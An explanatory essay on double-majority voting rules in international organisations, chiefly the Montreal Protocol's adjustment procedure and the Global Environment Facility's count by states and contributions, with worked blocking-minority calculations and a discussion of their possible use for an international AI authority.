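# Double majorities across developed and developing countries, and whether they could work for AI

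## What a double majority is and what problem it answers

A double majority is a voting rule under which a decision must pass two counts. In some versions, the counts cover different voters, so that developed and developing states, for example, must each produce their own majority. In others, the same voters are counted twice, once by the number of states in favour and once by the money those states contribute. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances, the Global Environment Facility (a fund for environmental projects) and the Council of the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, all use versions of this rule. Members of an international authority for artificial intelligence would be just as unequal, since a few states host most frontier AI development and the computing power behind it.

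### The dispute over votes

Most international organisations give every member state the same vote, on the principle that sovereign states are legally equal. But members contribute very different amounts to the budget. O'Neill and Peleg (2000), in *Reconciling Power and Equality in International Organizations*, pointed out that Japan paid about 1,600 times as much into the regular United Nations budget as Bangladesh did, though each had one vote. Under equal voting, the many poorer states can commit the money of the few that pay the most, or set terms for a technology that only a few possess.

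Developed countries can stop paying when they are outvoted. In 1966 developing countries used their majority in the UN General Assembly to create a lending body that they controlled, the UN Capital Development Fund. Developed countries disliked its voting structure and withheld their money, and the legal scholar Zamora (1980), in *Voting in International Economic Organizations*, judged the fund a failure. In 1985 the US Congress voted to cut the American contribution to the UN by a fifth unless the organisation adopted weighted voting on its budget.

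Weighted voting, which gives some members more votes than others, usually according to what they pay, creates the opposite problem. At the International Monetary Fund, each member receives a fixed number of "basic votes" plus further votes tied to the size of its economy. O'Neill and Peleg found that basic votes fell from 11 percent of the total in 1946 to about 2 percent by 2000, as inflation and growth increased the rest. They have since recovered to around 5 percent, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal research note. Developing countries opposed such systems in the 1960s and 1970s, although Forethought notes that some still supported weighted votes in development banks and commodity agreements. When developing countries failed to win equal votes at the founding of the International Fund for Agricultural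 Development in 1976, they declared that they would keep fighting for them in every international forum.

So each of the simple rules gives one side control of the organisation and gives the other a reason to stay away. A double majority is meant to make the support of both sides necessary.

### Thresholds, blocks and defaults

A simple majority means more than half of the votes cast. A supermajority is any higher share fixed in advance, such as 60 percent or two thirds. Consensus means that the body adopts a text without voting because no member formally objects. Zamora called this a type of informal unanimity, though a lone objector can force a vote and may then lose it. The formal voting rule matters even in bodies that seldom vote, because every member can work out who would win.

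A state wants to know both how many votes are needed to pass a decision and how many can stop one. The smallest number or share of votes that can stop a decision is called the blocking minority. O'Neill and Peleg gave the example of a committee whose three members hold one, three and three votes. If a motion needs four votes, any two members can pass it, so all three have equal power. If it needs five, the member with one vote can still vote but can never change the result.

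The value of a block depends on the default outcome, meaning what happens if the body reaches no decision. Usually things stay as they are, but at the World Trade Organization a ruling in a trade dispute takes effect unless the members agree by consensus to reject it. A right to block is very useful to a state that is content with the default, but of very little use to one that urgently needs a decision.

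A veto gives one state the right to block a decision. In the UN Security Council, a resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes, but any of the five permanent members can defeat it. A double majority gives the blocking right to a group, whose members must agree among themselves to use it. A double majority also differs from a single high threshold.

### Thirty developed and seventy developing states

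Suppose an organisation has 30 developed and 70 developing member states, and all of them vote on a proposal to impose a levy on the developed states to pay for equipment in the developing ones.

| Rule | Votes needed | Can the 70 pass it alone? | Fewest states that can block | Can the 30 block it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 51 of 100 | Yes, with 19 to spare | Any 50 | No, they need 20 developing states |
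| Two thirds | 67 of 100 | Yes, with 3 to spare | Any 34 | No, they need 4 developing states |
| Separate majorities | 16 of the 30 and 36 of the 70 | No, they need 16 developed states | 15 developed or 35 developing | Yes, any 15 of them can |

The 30 developed states cannot pass anything by themselves under any of these rules. The rules differ in whether other states can pass measures against them. Under the two-thirds rule, the developed states are four votes short of a block. They could block a measure alone only if the threshold rose to 71 votes, and even then all 30 would have to vote together.

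If the organisation used a single threshold, it would have to require 86 votes to let 15 developed states stop a proposal. Any 15 members could then stop any proposal, including 15 developing states with a grievance unrelated to the levy. Separate majorities give this protection to a particular group without changing the general threshold.

A double majority can also be easier to reach than a two-thirds majority. A proposal with 52 votes passes if 16 come from developed states and 36 from developing ones, though it would fall 15 votes short of two thirds. But a proposal with 85 votes fails if the missing 15 all belong to developed states. The result depends more on where support comes from than on how much there is, so an organisation may also require an overall supermajority, as the Montreal Protocol does.

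Separate majorities don't protect a minority inside a bloc. The passing coalition of 52 leaves 48 states on the losing side, and the rule doesn't help them even if 34 of them are small island states in the bloc of 70. Each member also comes closer to having a veto as its bloc gets smaller. Blocking a measure takes 15 states in a bloc of 30 but only two in a bloc of four.

If the 30 states pay 80 percent of the budget and votes are proportional to payment, they can pass any decision on their own. If a decision needs both a majority of states and a majority of the money, they can no longer do this, but any of them that together pay half the budget can still block a decision, however few they are.

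O'Neill and Peleg found this rule in use in 1635 in Kremsier, a Jewish community in Moravia. By local custom, a candidate for synagogue official needed a majority of both people and money. In one election, 40 of the 45 members supported the same candidate, but the five opponents, a rich man, his two sons and his two sons-in-law, together paid 60 percent of the tithes. The candidate's supporters asked Rabbi Menahem Mendel Krochmal to set the custom aside as unfair and unworkable. He upheld it, partly because it was the custom and partly because he thought those who would pay more for the official deserved more say in choosing him.

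O'Neill and Peleg recommended the same rule to international bodies, with a threshold of one half on both counts, and found from UN voting records that it would defeat only slightly more motions overall than a simple majority would. That finding is less reassuring where one member pays more than half of the money, because the count by money then gives that member a veto.

### The theory of separate consent

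Zamora's article is the standard older survey of how economic organisations adapt their voting to unequal members. They can weight votes, reserve seats on executive bodies, or require special majorities for important decisions. Special majorities required in more than one bloc are called "concurrent majorities". Zamora cited a study of 80 governmental organisations, which found that those dealing with matters vital to their members were the most likely to have strict voting requirements.

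Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, describe a trade-off between two kinds of cost. Decision costs are the time and bargaining it takes to get enough states to agree, and exploitation costs are the losses that fall on states when others outvote them. Raising the voting threshold lowers exploitation costs but raises decision costs. Under unanimity, no state can be exploited, but very little may pass. Decision costs can themselves become a political issue, as in 2014, when the slow pace of global trade talks led to calls for the World Trade Organization to reform its consensus procedure (Gould 2016). Posner and Sykes expected groups of similar states to accept weaker voting rules, since they have less to fear from one another.

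Posner and Sykes use the term cameralism for a system in which states with similar interests sit together in separate chambers, each of which must approve a resolution. In the example above, cameralism lowers exploitation costs for the developed states as a group without requiring 86 votes for everything, and it adds decision costs mainly on questions that divide the two blocs. Posner and Sykes judged all existing systems unsatisfactory, including this one. They thought the main obstacle to a better one was the intellectual difficulty of designing a rule that is both efficient and protective, more than the selfishness of great powers. They suggested quadratic voting, in which each additional vote a member casts on an issue costs it more than the last, but conceded that states were unlikely to adopt it soon.

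A more formal argument for chambers comes from the political scientist Bräuninger, in *When Simple Voting Doesn't Work*. He modelled each state as having an ideal policy, a point in a space with *n* dimensions, one for each matter in dispute. Each state prefers policies closer to its own point. The states sit in *k* chambers, and a change needs a simple majority in every chamber. The "core" is the set of policies that no coalition with the power to do so would replace. Where every chamber has an odd number of members, Bräuninger proved that

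dim(core) ≤ min(*k* − 1, *n*).

With two chambers, then, the stable outcomes form at most a line between the two groups, however many matters are in dispute. In the example, the line might represent the size of the levy, which the blocs have to settle by bargaining. Majorities inside each bloc can settle disagreements that cut across both blocs, such as which technical standard the equipment should meet, without a bargain between the blocs.

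The result comes with conditions. The core may be empty, meaning that no outcome is stable, and it usually is when there are more issues in dispute than chambers. Chambers work best when each consists of states that the organisation cannot do without and whose interests differ clearly from those of the other chambers. Where no such lasting division exists, Bräuninger thought a single count might work better, because each added veto brings some risk of deadlock.

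### Calhoun's concurrent majority

The best-known general defence of separate consent, and the most compromised, is John C. Calhoun's *A Disquisition on Government*, published in 1851 after his death. Calhoun, a senator from South Carolina and former US vice-president, distinguished the numerical majority, which treats a community as one body with one interest, from the concurrent majority, which takes the opinion of each major interest separately and requires all of them to consent.

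Calhoun argued that every community contains groups with conflicting interests, and that each tries to gain control of the government. Where no group is strong enough alone, several combine into a majority and use its power at the expense of the rest. He said this happens even under laws that look equal. In taxation, for example, a government collects money from everyone and spends it on some, so one part of the community always pays in more than it gets back. Calhoun thought written limits on the majority's power would not hold, because the majority also controls how the government interprets them. He concluded that the only secure protection was to give each group "a negative on the others", or a veto.

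He answered the worry about paralysis by arguing that if nothing can happen without everyone's consent, and the alternative is anarchy, which all parties dread, necessity will force them to compromise. The argument is weakest where it assumes that all parties dread the alternative. Deadlock lets an interest that already has what it wants keep it, so the threat of deadlock doesn't push that interest to compromise.

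Calhoun designed his theory principally to defend slaveholders, according to an essay in Liberty Fund's *John C. Calhoun and the Merits of Minority Rights* (2021). He treated white slaveholders as a minority whose interests deserved a veto and did not count the people they enslaved at all. The essay grants that Calhoun understood how a lasting majority can exploit a lasting minority, but argues that his remedy is unworkable and likely to end in gridlock and disunion.

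The device has nevertheless attracted people with very different aims. The political scientist Arend Lijphart drew on Calhoun for his theory of power-sharing in divided democracies, according to Current (2021), citing James H. Read. *Calhoun, Lani Guinier, and Minority Rights* (2013) finds a resemblance between Calhoun's ideas and the minority veto associated with Guinier, a civil-rights lawyer who wanted fairer treatment for minorities under majority rule.

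That history suggests judging a blocking right by whom and what it protects. Levitsky and Ziblatt (2025) take the same position on limits to majorities in general in *When Should the Majority Rule?*. They defend limits that secure individual liberties and fair elections, and reject those that let a minority obstruct ordinary laws. They also note that limits on majorities have often protected powerful groups, including slaveholders, who won this protection because they could have prevented the founding agreement.

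Their test is meant for democracies and fits states less well. A majority of states may contain a minority of the world's people, and a state that dislikes the terms can decline to join. Powerful states obtain blocking rights because they can stay out, but that does not justify any particular use of those rights. When the 30 developed states in the example refuse a levy they never agreed to, they are protecting themselves from the majority. If they used the same 15 votes to continue a practice that harms the other 70, they would be much closer to Calhoun's slaveholders.

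### Exporters, importers and the UNCTAD groups

The case for a double majority is fairly strong in commodity agreements, treaties that regulated trade in goods such as sugar, coffee and tin. In the typical arrangement that O'Neill and Peleg describe, exporting states held 1,000 votes and importing states another 1,000. Each side divided 100 of its votes equally among its members and the rest by size, and a decision needed a simple or two-thirds majority on both sides. Neither side could therefore impose terms on the other. Because the treaties governed trade, exporters and importers were the natural blocs, and trade figures were an obvious basis for allocating votes.

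Giving two sides equal votes protects each side less than requiring a majority of both. The African Development Fund, created in 1973, gave 1,000 votes to the members of the African Development Bank and 1,000 to the developed countries that joined as donors. If a decision needed only a simple majority of all the votes, neither side could win alone, but a united side would need just one member of the other side to join it. Under a double majority, it would need a majority of the other side. Zamora thought the donors accepted equal totals partly because the fund mattered little to their own economies.

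The UN Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD), founded in 1964, was the first organisation to formalise voting by political bloc rather than by trade role. Developing countries promoted it as an alternative to the existing trade system. By 1980 it had 116 developing, 29 developed and 9 socialist members. With three quarters of the membership, the developing countries could win a vote on their own, but they could not make the developed countries open their markets. UNCTAD therefore had a formal conciliation procedure for seeking a common position before a vote. Members never used it, according to Forethought, and the blocs reached informal consensus instead.

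Zamora cited a study which found that bargaining by bloc had hardened each group's position and delayed agreement in the law of the sea negotiations of the 1970s. Those negotiations used a variation on the UNCTAD groups.

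## Separate majorities that bind outvoted states: the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol is the 1987 treaty that controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its first limits covered chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and aerosols, and halons, used in fire extinguishers, and its parties have since added several more groups. It has 198 parties, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026), which amounts to universal membership. Developing countries that used little of these chemicals per person are called Article 5 parties, after the article that gives them later deadlines and access to a fund. The other parties, mostly developed countries, pay into it.

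Under most treaties, a change binds only the states that ratify it. But the parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten its limits by a vote that also binds the outvoted states, if the winning side includes a majority of developed countries and a majority of developing countries.

### The steps of an adjustment

An adjustment changes the limits on a chemical that the Protocol already covers. Article 2(9) sets out the procedure, and its current text is in the Centre for International Law's *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, which consolidates changes up to 2018.

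Panels of scientific and technical experts assess the control measures at least every four years, and the parties must base any adjustment on these assessments. The Secretariat, the Protocol's permanent staff, must then circulate a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that will consider it, so a majority cannot surprise other states with a new deadline during the meeting.

At the meeting, the parties must make every effort to reach consensus. If those efforts fail, they may vote "as a last resort". Of the parties present and voting, the proposal then needs the support of two thirds overall, a majority of the Article 5 parties, and a majority of the other parties. Parties that abstain or don't attend don't count toward any of these totals.

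After the parties adopt an adjustment, the UN Secretary-General notifies them all, and the adjustment takes effect six months after that notification unless the decision sets a different date. No parliament has to ratify it, and no state can exempt itself, because the Protocol forbids reservations. The notification can come a few months after the meeting. For example, a set of adjustments that the parties agreed in Copenhagen in November 1992 took effect on 22 September 1993, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993).

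### From consumption to separate majorities

Under the original 1987 rule, an adjustment needed the support of two thirds of the parties voting, and those parties had to account for at least half of all the parties' consumption of the controlled chemicals (production plus imports minus exports). This closely resembled the count by people and money in Kremsier, but used consumption of the chemicals where Kremsier used tithes.

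The original treaty also used consumption thresholds in other rules. The Protocol could enter into force only when at least eleven members had ratified it and together accounted for two thirds of world consumption in 1986. It also scheduled a cut in CFC use to half of the 1986 level unless the parties voted to cancel it. Cancellation required two thirds of the parties voting, representing two thirds of consumption, according to the text reprinted in *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2018). The largest consumers could therefore block a cancellation but could not cancel the cut on their own.

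In June 1990 the parties met in London and replaced the consumption test for adjustments with the two separate majorities. The Ozone Secretariat's *The London Amendment (1990)* (1990) contains the new wording but no explanation for it. The rest of the amendment suggests a reason. In it, the parties extended the Protocol to more chemicals and created a fund, paid for by developed countries, to help developing countries comply. They also recognised that developing countries' capacity to meet their obligations would depend on that money and on access to new technology. China and India were still outside the treaty. The consumption test gave the most weight to the states that used the most of the chemicals, so the parties could hardly expect states that used little to give up the chemicals under that rule.

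Developed states also had a reason to drop the consumption test, because it would have stopped protecting them as they complied. Suppose that developed parties consume 85 units of CFCs and developing parties 15. The developed parties can block any adjustment, since no proposal can reach half of total consumption without some of them. But their deadlines come earlier, and once their consumption falls to zero, the developing parties account for all that remains and the developed parties have no weight in the count. Nothing in the amendment shows that the negotiators had this in mind, but requiring a majority of developed states protects them even after they stop using the chemicals.

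The London rule also changed the effect of missing a vote. The old test measured support against the consumption of all parties, so a large consumer that stayed away in effect voted no. Under the new rule, a state can help defeat a proposal only by turning up and voting against it.

### Who can block an adjustment now

The Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025) counted 147 Article 5 countries, which leaves 51 other parties. One of the 51 is the European Union, which can vote on behalf of its member states or let them vote themselves, but not both. The parties therefore have at most 197 votes, 147 in the Article 5 bloc and 50 in the other.

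| Test | Votes needed if all vote | Fewest Article 5 parties that can block | Fewest other parties that can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of all parties | 132 of 197 | 66 | All 50 are too few; they need 16 Article 5 parties |
| Majority of Article 5 parties | 74 of 147 | 74 | None can |
| Majority of the other parties | 26 of 50 | None can | 25 |

With these numbers, the requirement for a majority of Article 5 parties has no effect, because any proposal that passes the two-thirds test also meets it. Two-thirds is 132 votes, so even if all 50 of the other parties support a proposal, it still needs votes from 82 of the 147 Article 5 parties, which is more than the 74 needed for a majority. If 66 Article 5 parties oppose a proposal, it fails the two-thirds test.

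This follows from the relative size of the blocs. Let *A* be the number of Article 5 parties voting and *D* the number of other parties voting. A proposal needs 2(*A* + *D*)/3 votes. At most *D* of these can come from the other parties, so the Article 5 parties must supply at least

2(*A* + *D*)/3 − *D* = (2*A* − *D*)/3.

This is more than half of *A* exactly when *A* is more than 2*D*. So if the larger bloc has more than twice as many voters as the smaller one, any proposal with two thirds of the votes also has a majority of the larger bloc. If the overall requirement were 60 percent, the larger bloc would have to be more than four times the size of the smaller one to make its separate majority redundant, and if it were three quarters, the larger bloc would only have to be larger.

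Requiring a separate majority of developed states protects them from being outvoted. Otherwise, the Article 5 (developing) parties could pass an adjustment by themselves with 15 votes to spare. The rule lets any 25 developed states block an adjustment, although they have only about 13 percent of all votes. The two-thirds threshold protects developing states, but less strongly, since they need 66 votes to block an adjustment, or about 45 percent of their bloc.

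Blocking power is also unevenly spread among developed states. The rule gives no single country a veto, however large its chemical industry, but the European Union's 27 members can together block an adjustment. The remaining 23 developed and other non-Article 5 states, which include the United States, Japan and Russia, would be two votes short of blocking one even if they all voted together.

Attendance changes the figures but usually not the pattern. The Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Sixth Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties* (2026) put attendance at about 150 parties. If 110 Article 5 parties and 40 others voted, a proposal would need 100 votes, and any 20 of the 40 could block it. The Article 5 majority would matter only if many developing countries did not vote. For example, if 100 Article 5 parties voted and all 50 other parties supported a proposal, it could reach two thirds with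 the support of 50 Article 5 parties, but it would fail because 50 is not a majority of the 100.

The separate majority of developing states mattered more when fewer of them belonged. In a treaty with 30 members in each bloc, the developed states would need only ten developing states to reach two thirds of all members, but 16 to reach a majority of the developing bloc. The rule agreed in London protected both blocs, but the protection for developing states became redundant as more of them joined.

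### What needs an amendment

The parties can use Article 2(9) to change deadlines and quantities for chemicals that the Protocol already controls, and to revise the figures for how much damage each chemical does. Adding a new group of chemicals requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

The 1987 text had gone further, providing that a decision to add or remove a substance would take effect if two thirds of the parties voting accepted it. The London Amendment deleted that sentence. So at the meeting where developed and developing states agreed on how they could bind one another, they also limited that power to chemicals they had already agreed to control.

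If consensus fails, the parties can adopt an amendment with only a two-thirds vote and no separate count by bloc. This makes sense because a state that dislikes an amendment can decline to ratify it. A bloc most needs its own majority when its members cannot refuse a decision later.

This route can be much slower, as it was for hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). Manufacturers adopted HFCs as substitutes for older refrigerants because they do not damage the ozone layer, but many are powerful greenhouse gases. HFC-134a, for instance, warms the climate 1,430 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide over a century. Because HFCs were not on the Protocol's lists, the parties needed an amendment to control them. They agreed on one in Kigali, Rwanda, on 15 October 2016, after seven years of negotiation. Almost ten years later, 175 of the 198 parties had ratified it, according to the Ozone Secretariat's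 *Kigali Amendment* (2026). The other 23 are not obliged to reduce HFCs.

A state can choose whether to ratify the Kigali Amendment and accept controls on HFCs. But the text in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024) allows the parties to adjust the agreed HFC limits later under Article 2(9). If a state ratifies, the other parties can therefore outvote it on how strict those limits should be.

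The same condition applies to adjustments, which Article 2(9) makes "binding on all Parties". An adjustment cannot impose limits on a state that never accepted the amendment bringing the chemical under control. By July 1993 only 65 parties had ratified the London Amendment, so adjustments to the limits on the chemicals it added could then bind only those 65.

### The 2007 adjustment

The parties' most ambitious use of this power in recent decades concerned hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which were transitional replacements for CFCs. The common refrigerant HCFC-22 does about a twentieth as much damage to the ozone layer as the same weight of CFC-11. The parties had added HCFCs to the treaty's controls by an amendment in 1992 but had given developing countries until 2040 to stop using them. Use was growing quickly, and HCFC-22 is also a strong greenhouse gas.

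Parties submitted several proposals for a faster schedule to the September 2007 meeting in Montreal. One came jointly from Argentina and Brazil and another from the United States, so the disagreement was not simply between developed and developing states. The parties reached consensus on 21 September, the last day of the meeting, and the new limits took effect in May 2008. The limits on consumption in Article 5 countries changed as follows.

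| From January | Limit before the adjustment | Limit after the adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | None | Average of 2009 and 2010 |
| 2015 | None | 90 percent of that average |
| 2016 | Level of 2015 | 90 percent |
| 2020 | Level of 2015 | 65 percent |
| 2025 | Level of 2015 | 32.5 percent |
| 2030 | Level of 2015 | Zero, with a small allowance until 2040 |
| 2040 | Zero | Zero |

The allowance averages 2.5 percent a year over the 2030s and was meant mainly for servicing equipment already in use. Developed countries also accepted a deeper cut for 2010. In the same package, the parties promised that the fund would have enough money to cover developing countries' agreed compliance costs.

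It is hard to tell how much the voting rule contributed. Developing countries were giving up ten years of permitted use, and 66 of them could block such an adjustment today. Slightly fewer could have blocked it then, when the protocol had fewer members. That gave them some leverage in asking for money. But no vote was held, and they could also have asked for money if the rule had required unanimity.

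The benefit of not needing ratification is clearer. The new schedule applied within eight months to every party that had accepted the HCFC controls, and by 2014 all parties had accepted them. If the change had required an amendment, any state could have kept the old schedule by not ratifying it. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported in 2025 that developing countries were ahead of the required cuts, but it was concerned that HCFC production had exceeded consumption every year since 2014.

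Adjustments can also loosen the limits. In 2018 the parties extended the allowance for the 2030s to a few uses beyond refrigeration and air conditioning, including fire protection and the manufacture of rocket engines. The two-thirds rule and the separate majorities apply whether the parties are loosening or tightening a limit, so 25 developed states could block either change.

### The Multilateral Fund

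The fund created in London, the Multilateral Fund, pays the extra costs that developing countries incur when they replace controlled chemicals. Developed countries finance it, broadly in proportion to their assessed share of the UN budget. An Executive Committee of 14 parties oversees the spending. Each bloc has seven seats, although there are almost three times as many Article 5 parties as non-Article 5 parties. For 2026 the parties chose Brazil, Cameroon, Cuba, India, Kuwait, Lesotho and Mexico for the Article 5 seats, and Australia, Austria, Belgium, France, Japan, Kazakhstan and the United States for the others, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

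The committee's voting rule uses the same three tests as Article 2(9), again only if consensus fails. But because the two sides are equal in size, neither separate majority is redundant. If all 14 members vote, a decision needs ten votes overall and at least four from each side. Any four members from the same side can therefore block it, as can any five members overall.

The separate majorities still make only a small difference. A proposal with ten votes could have the support of five members on each side, six and four, or seven and three. Only the seven-three split fails, and any proposal with 11 or more votes passes all three tests. Because the two sides have equal seats and the threshold is two-thirds, a united side already needs at least three votes from the other, and the separate majorities raise this to four.

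The committee decides how to spend the money, but the full meeting of the parties sets the total by the same double majority, with 197 possible votes. Each bloc can block the other's preferred budget, but this power gives the contributing states more leverage because no new contributions are due if the parties reach no agreement. Developing countries that reject an offer as too low may therefore end up with less.

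The negotiations over the budget for 2027 to 2029 fit this pattern. The Ozone Secretariat reported in July 2026 that an expert panel had estimated the need at $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion. In November, according to the Secretariat, the parties settled on $695 million, of which only $360 million was new money and the rest was unspent from earlier years. The Environmental Investigation Agency had complained a year earlier that the fund was failing to spend its existing budget, which made a large increase harder to justify, so the gap does not prove that donors used their blocking power to impose a low figure.

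When a majority tightens a limit, a developing country that lacks the means to comply also has some recourse that a developed country does not. As an Article 5 party, it can notify the Secretariat that it has taken all practicable steps but cannot meet its obligations because funding or technology transfer has been inadequate. The parties must consider the case at their next meeting, and they decide what to do by the same double majority. Until that meeting, nobody can start the Protocol's non-compliance procedure against the country.

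### How far an adjustment binds

An outvoted state can leave the treaty. Under Article 19, a party that has been subject to the first CFC limits for four years can withdraw with one year's notice. An adjustment normally takes effect within that year, but its limits often start much later. A state that gave notice at the end of the 2007 meeting would have left the treaty in autumn 2008, more than a year before the first of the new HCFC limits applied. The double majority can therefore hold a state to a stricter schedule only as long as the state prefers that schedule to leaving and facing the trade limits on non-parties.

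A state can also remain a party and fail to apply the adjustment at home. In the United States, the Clean Air Act gives adjustments some force in domestic law. Its definition of the Montreal Protocol, in the U.S. Code (2021), includes "adjustments adopted by Parties thereto" as well as amendments that have entered into force. The Act also requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to write stricter rules when the Protocol's schedule becomes faster than the American one.

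But Congress made an exception for methyl bromide, a pesticide that farmers inject into soil, because it disliked the direction of the treaty. In 1997 the parties adjusted the Protocol to make developed countries stop using methyl bromide by 2005. Congress then instructed the EPA to follow the treaty's schedule as it stood on 21 October 1998, and to be no stricter. If the parties had later voted for an earlier deadline over American objections, the treaty would have bound the United States to meet it, but Congress's instruction would have prevented the EPA from carrying it out.

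The best-known American case on the Protocol also concerned methyl bromide. The ban allows exemptions for "critical uses" that the parties agree to. The parties deadlocked over these exemptions in November 2003 and had to hold an extraordinary meeting the following March, where they allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes for 2005. Of this, 7,659 tonnes could be newly produced, and the rest had to come from existing stocks. They added that governments should take available stocks into account when authorising methyl bromide use. The EPA permitted the full 7,659 tonnes of new production, although American stocks were apparently at least as large as the whole 2005 allowance. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued the EPA.

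The NRDC lost *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), in which the D.C. Circuit held that the parties' decisions on critical uses were not "law" under the Clean Air Act and that federal courts could not enforce them. The court treated the decisions as political commitments, which other governments could enforce only by negotiation. If such decisions were law, it reasoned, Congress would either have given lawmaking power to an international body or allowed changes to a treaty without the Senate's consent, and both would raise serious constitutional problems. Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006) noted that other legal commentators paid a lot of attention to this part of the reasoning.

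The ruling does not settle whether an adjustment would be enforceable. The NRDC and the EPA agreed that the critical-use decisions were not adjustments, and one of the three judges wrote separately to stress how narrow the holding was. The case for treating an adjustment as law is stronger, since the Senate consented to a treaty that provided for adjustments and Congress mentioned them by name in the Act. But the constitutional worry applies to them at least as strongly, because they too change American obligations without a new Senate vote. An American company would have a serious argument against an adjustment adopted over its government's opposition.

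No court has had to consider that situation, because it has apparently never arisen. The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from seven meetings between 1990 and 2018 and describes them all as "agreed". A list of titles is weak evidence, but there is no known case of an adjustment going to a vote. The parties also avoid votes on much smaller matters. The Eastern European and Central Asian states had been unable to agree on the seats on a committee, so in 2026 the parties held an extraordinary meeting to fill them. They elected the members by acclamation after Uzbekistan withdrew its candidacy. The treaty has included the power to bind an outvoted state since 1987, but it is uncertain whether a large state would comply if the others used it.

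## A majority of members and a majority of money: the Global Environment Facility

The Global Environment Facility (GEF) gives grants to developing countries for projects on biodiversity, climate change, international waters, land degradation and toxic chemicals. Its members vote as one group, but the GEF counts their votes twice, first by the number of states and then by the money each has contributed, and a decision needs 60 percent on both counts. Rabbi Krochmal upheld the same rule in Kremsier, with thresholds of a half. The Montreal Protocol instead divides its parties into two groups and requires a majority in each.

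The GEF has 186 member states, which it calls participants. They meet in an Assembly about every four years, and a Council of 32 members takes most decisions in between. Sixteen Council members come from developing countries, 14 from developed countries, and two from central and eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. Each represents a constituency of one or more states.

### How the GEF counts votes

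The GEF's charter, the *Instrument for the Establishment of the Restructured Global Environment Facility* (2011), sets out the voting rule in paragraph 25 (now paragraph 26). The Council must first seek consensus. If all practicable efforts fail on a matter of substance, any Council member can require a formal vote. The proposal then needs the support of 60 percent of all participants, and its supporters must also account for 60 percent of all contributions.

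Both thresholds are shares of all members and all contributions, including those of states that don't vote, so abstaining has the same effect as voting against. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, abstaining states are not counted.

A state's weight in the second count depends on its total contributions since the GEF began. These include payments to the pilot fund of 1991 to 1994 and the grant value of projects that the state financed alongside that fund. The rule refers to "actual" contributions, which suggests that unpaid pledges do not count.

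Because the count of contributions is cumulative, it changes slowly. Donors had pledged about $24.9 billion by September 2025, according to a GEF financial report (2025), and the 2022–2026 funding round made up 19 percent of that. A new donor that supplied a tenth of that round would have less than 2 percent of the vote by money. A donor that stops paying keeps credit for its past contributions, so its share of the vote falls only as others pay more. Donors initially pledged $3.9 billion for the following round, according to the IISD's *GEF-9 Replenishment Represents Renewed Confidence in Multilateralism*. A state with 14 percent of the earlier total that gave nothing to this round would still have about 12 percent. Under the original Montreal rule, by contrast, states would have lost their weight as they stopped using the chemicals.

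Each Council member casts the votes of all the states in a constituency and can split them if those states disagree. Under the Council's rules (GEF, 2024), the chair calls the members in turn, each reports a yes, a no or an abstention for every state represented, and the record shows each state's vote. The Council also cannot vote on a motion until the meeting after the one at which members receive it in writing. The Council normally meets twice a year, so states have about six months to reach a compromise before a vote.

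The division of Council seats therefore does not affect the result of a formal vote, but it does affect whether the Council can meet. Two thirds of the members, or 22, must be present, so any 11 can prevent a meeting by staying away. The developed and the developing countries each have more than 11 seats, so either group could do this.

### Who can block a decision

| Count | Needed to pass | Enough to block | Enough to block if a simple majority were sufficient |
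|---|---|---|---|
| States | 112 of 186 | 75 | 93 |
| Contributions | 60 percent | More than 40 percent | 50 percent |

No state can block a decision alone. The United States had supplied 13.9 percent of all contributions through the round agreed in 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Environmental Financing*. In the 2022–2026 round, 29 donors together contributed $4.66 billion (GEF 2026). The GEF calculates shares in special drawing rights (SDRs), an International Monetary Fund unit that was worth about $1.41 for this purpose.

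| Donor, 2022–2026 | Millions of SDRs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 575 | 17.4 percent |
| Japan | 451 | 13.7 percent |
| United States | 425 | 12.9 percent |
| These three together | 1,451 | 44.0 percent |
| The other 26 donors | about 1,850 | 56.0 percent |

The American pledge was about $600 million, or 425 million SDRs. Press coverage has given the three largest amounts as dollars rather than SDRs, which would reduce their combined share to 31 percent.

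On these shares, Germany, Japan and the United States could block a decision together, but no two of them could. If a simple majority of the money were enough, as O'Neill and Peleg recommended, the other 26 donors could outvote all three. An actual vote would use cumulative shares, which differ somewhat from those of a single round, so blocking would probably take three or four of the largest donors.

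### Protection without named blocs

The GEF's rule does not mention developed or developing states, or donors or recipients. It protects recipients, who are numerous, by requiring a majority of states, and donors by requiring a majority of contributions.

The GEF lists 40 countries that have contributed at some point, which leaves 146 that never have. If all 40 contributors support a proposal, it still needs 72 non-contributors to reach 112, and a majority of non-contributors would be 74. The count of states therefore protects non-contributors almost as well as requiring a separate majority of them would. It protects them better when the contributors disagree, because a proposal with the support of only 20 contributors needs 92 non-contributors.

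Donors are in a different position, because the count by money protects them in proportion to what they have paid. If the rule were a separate majority of the 29 recent donors, any 15 of them could block a proposal. Under the count by money, the 15 smallest could not, because on the shares above they have at most about 32 percent of the money. A proposal could therefore pass with most donors opposed if the largest ones supported it. In the Montreal Protocol's majority of developed countries, by contrast, Luxembourg's vote counts as much as Japan's.

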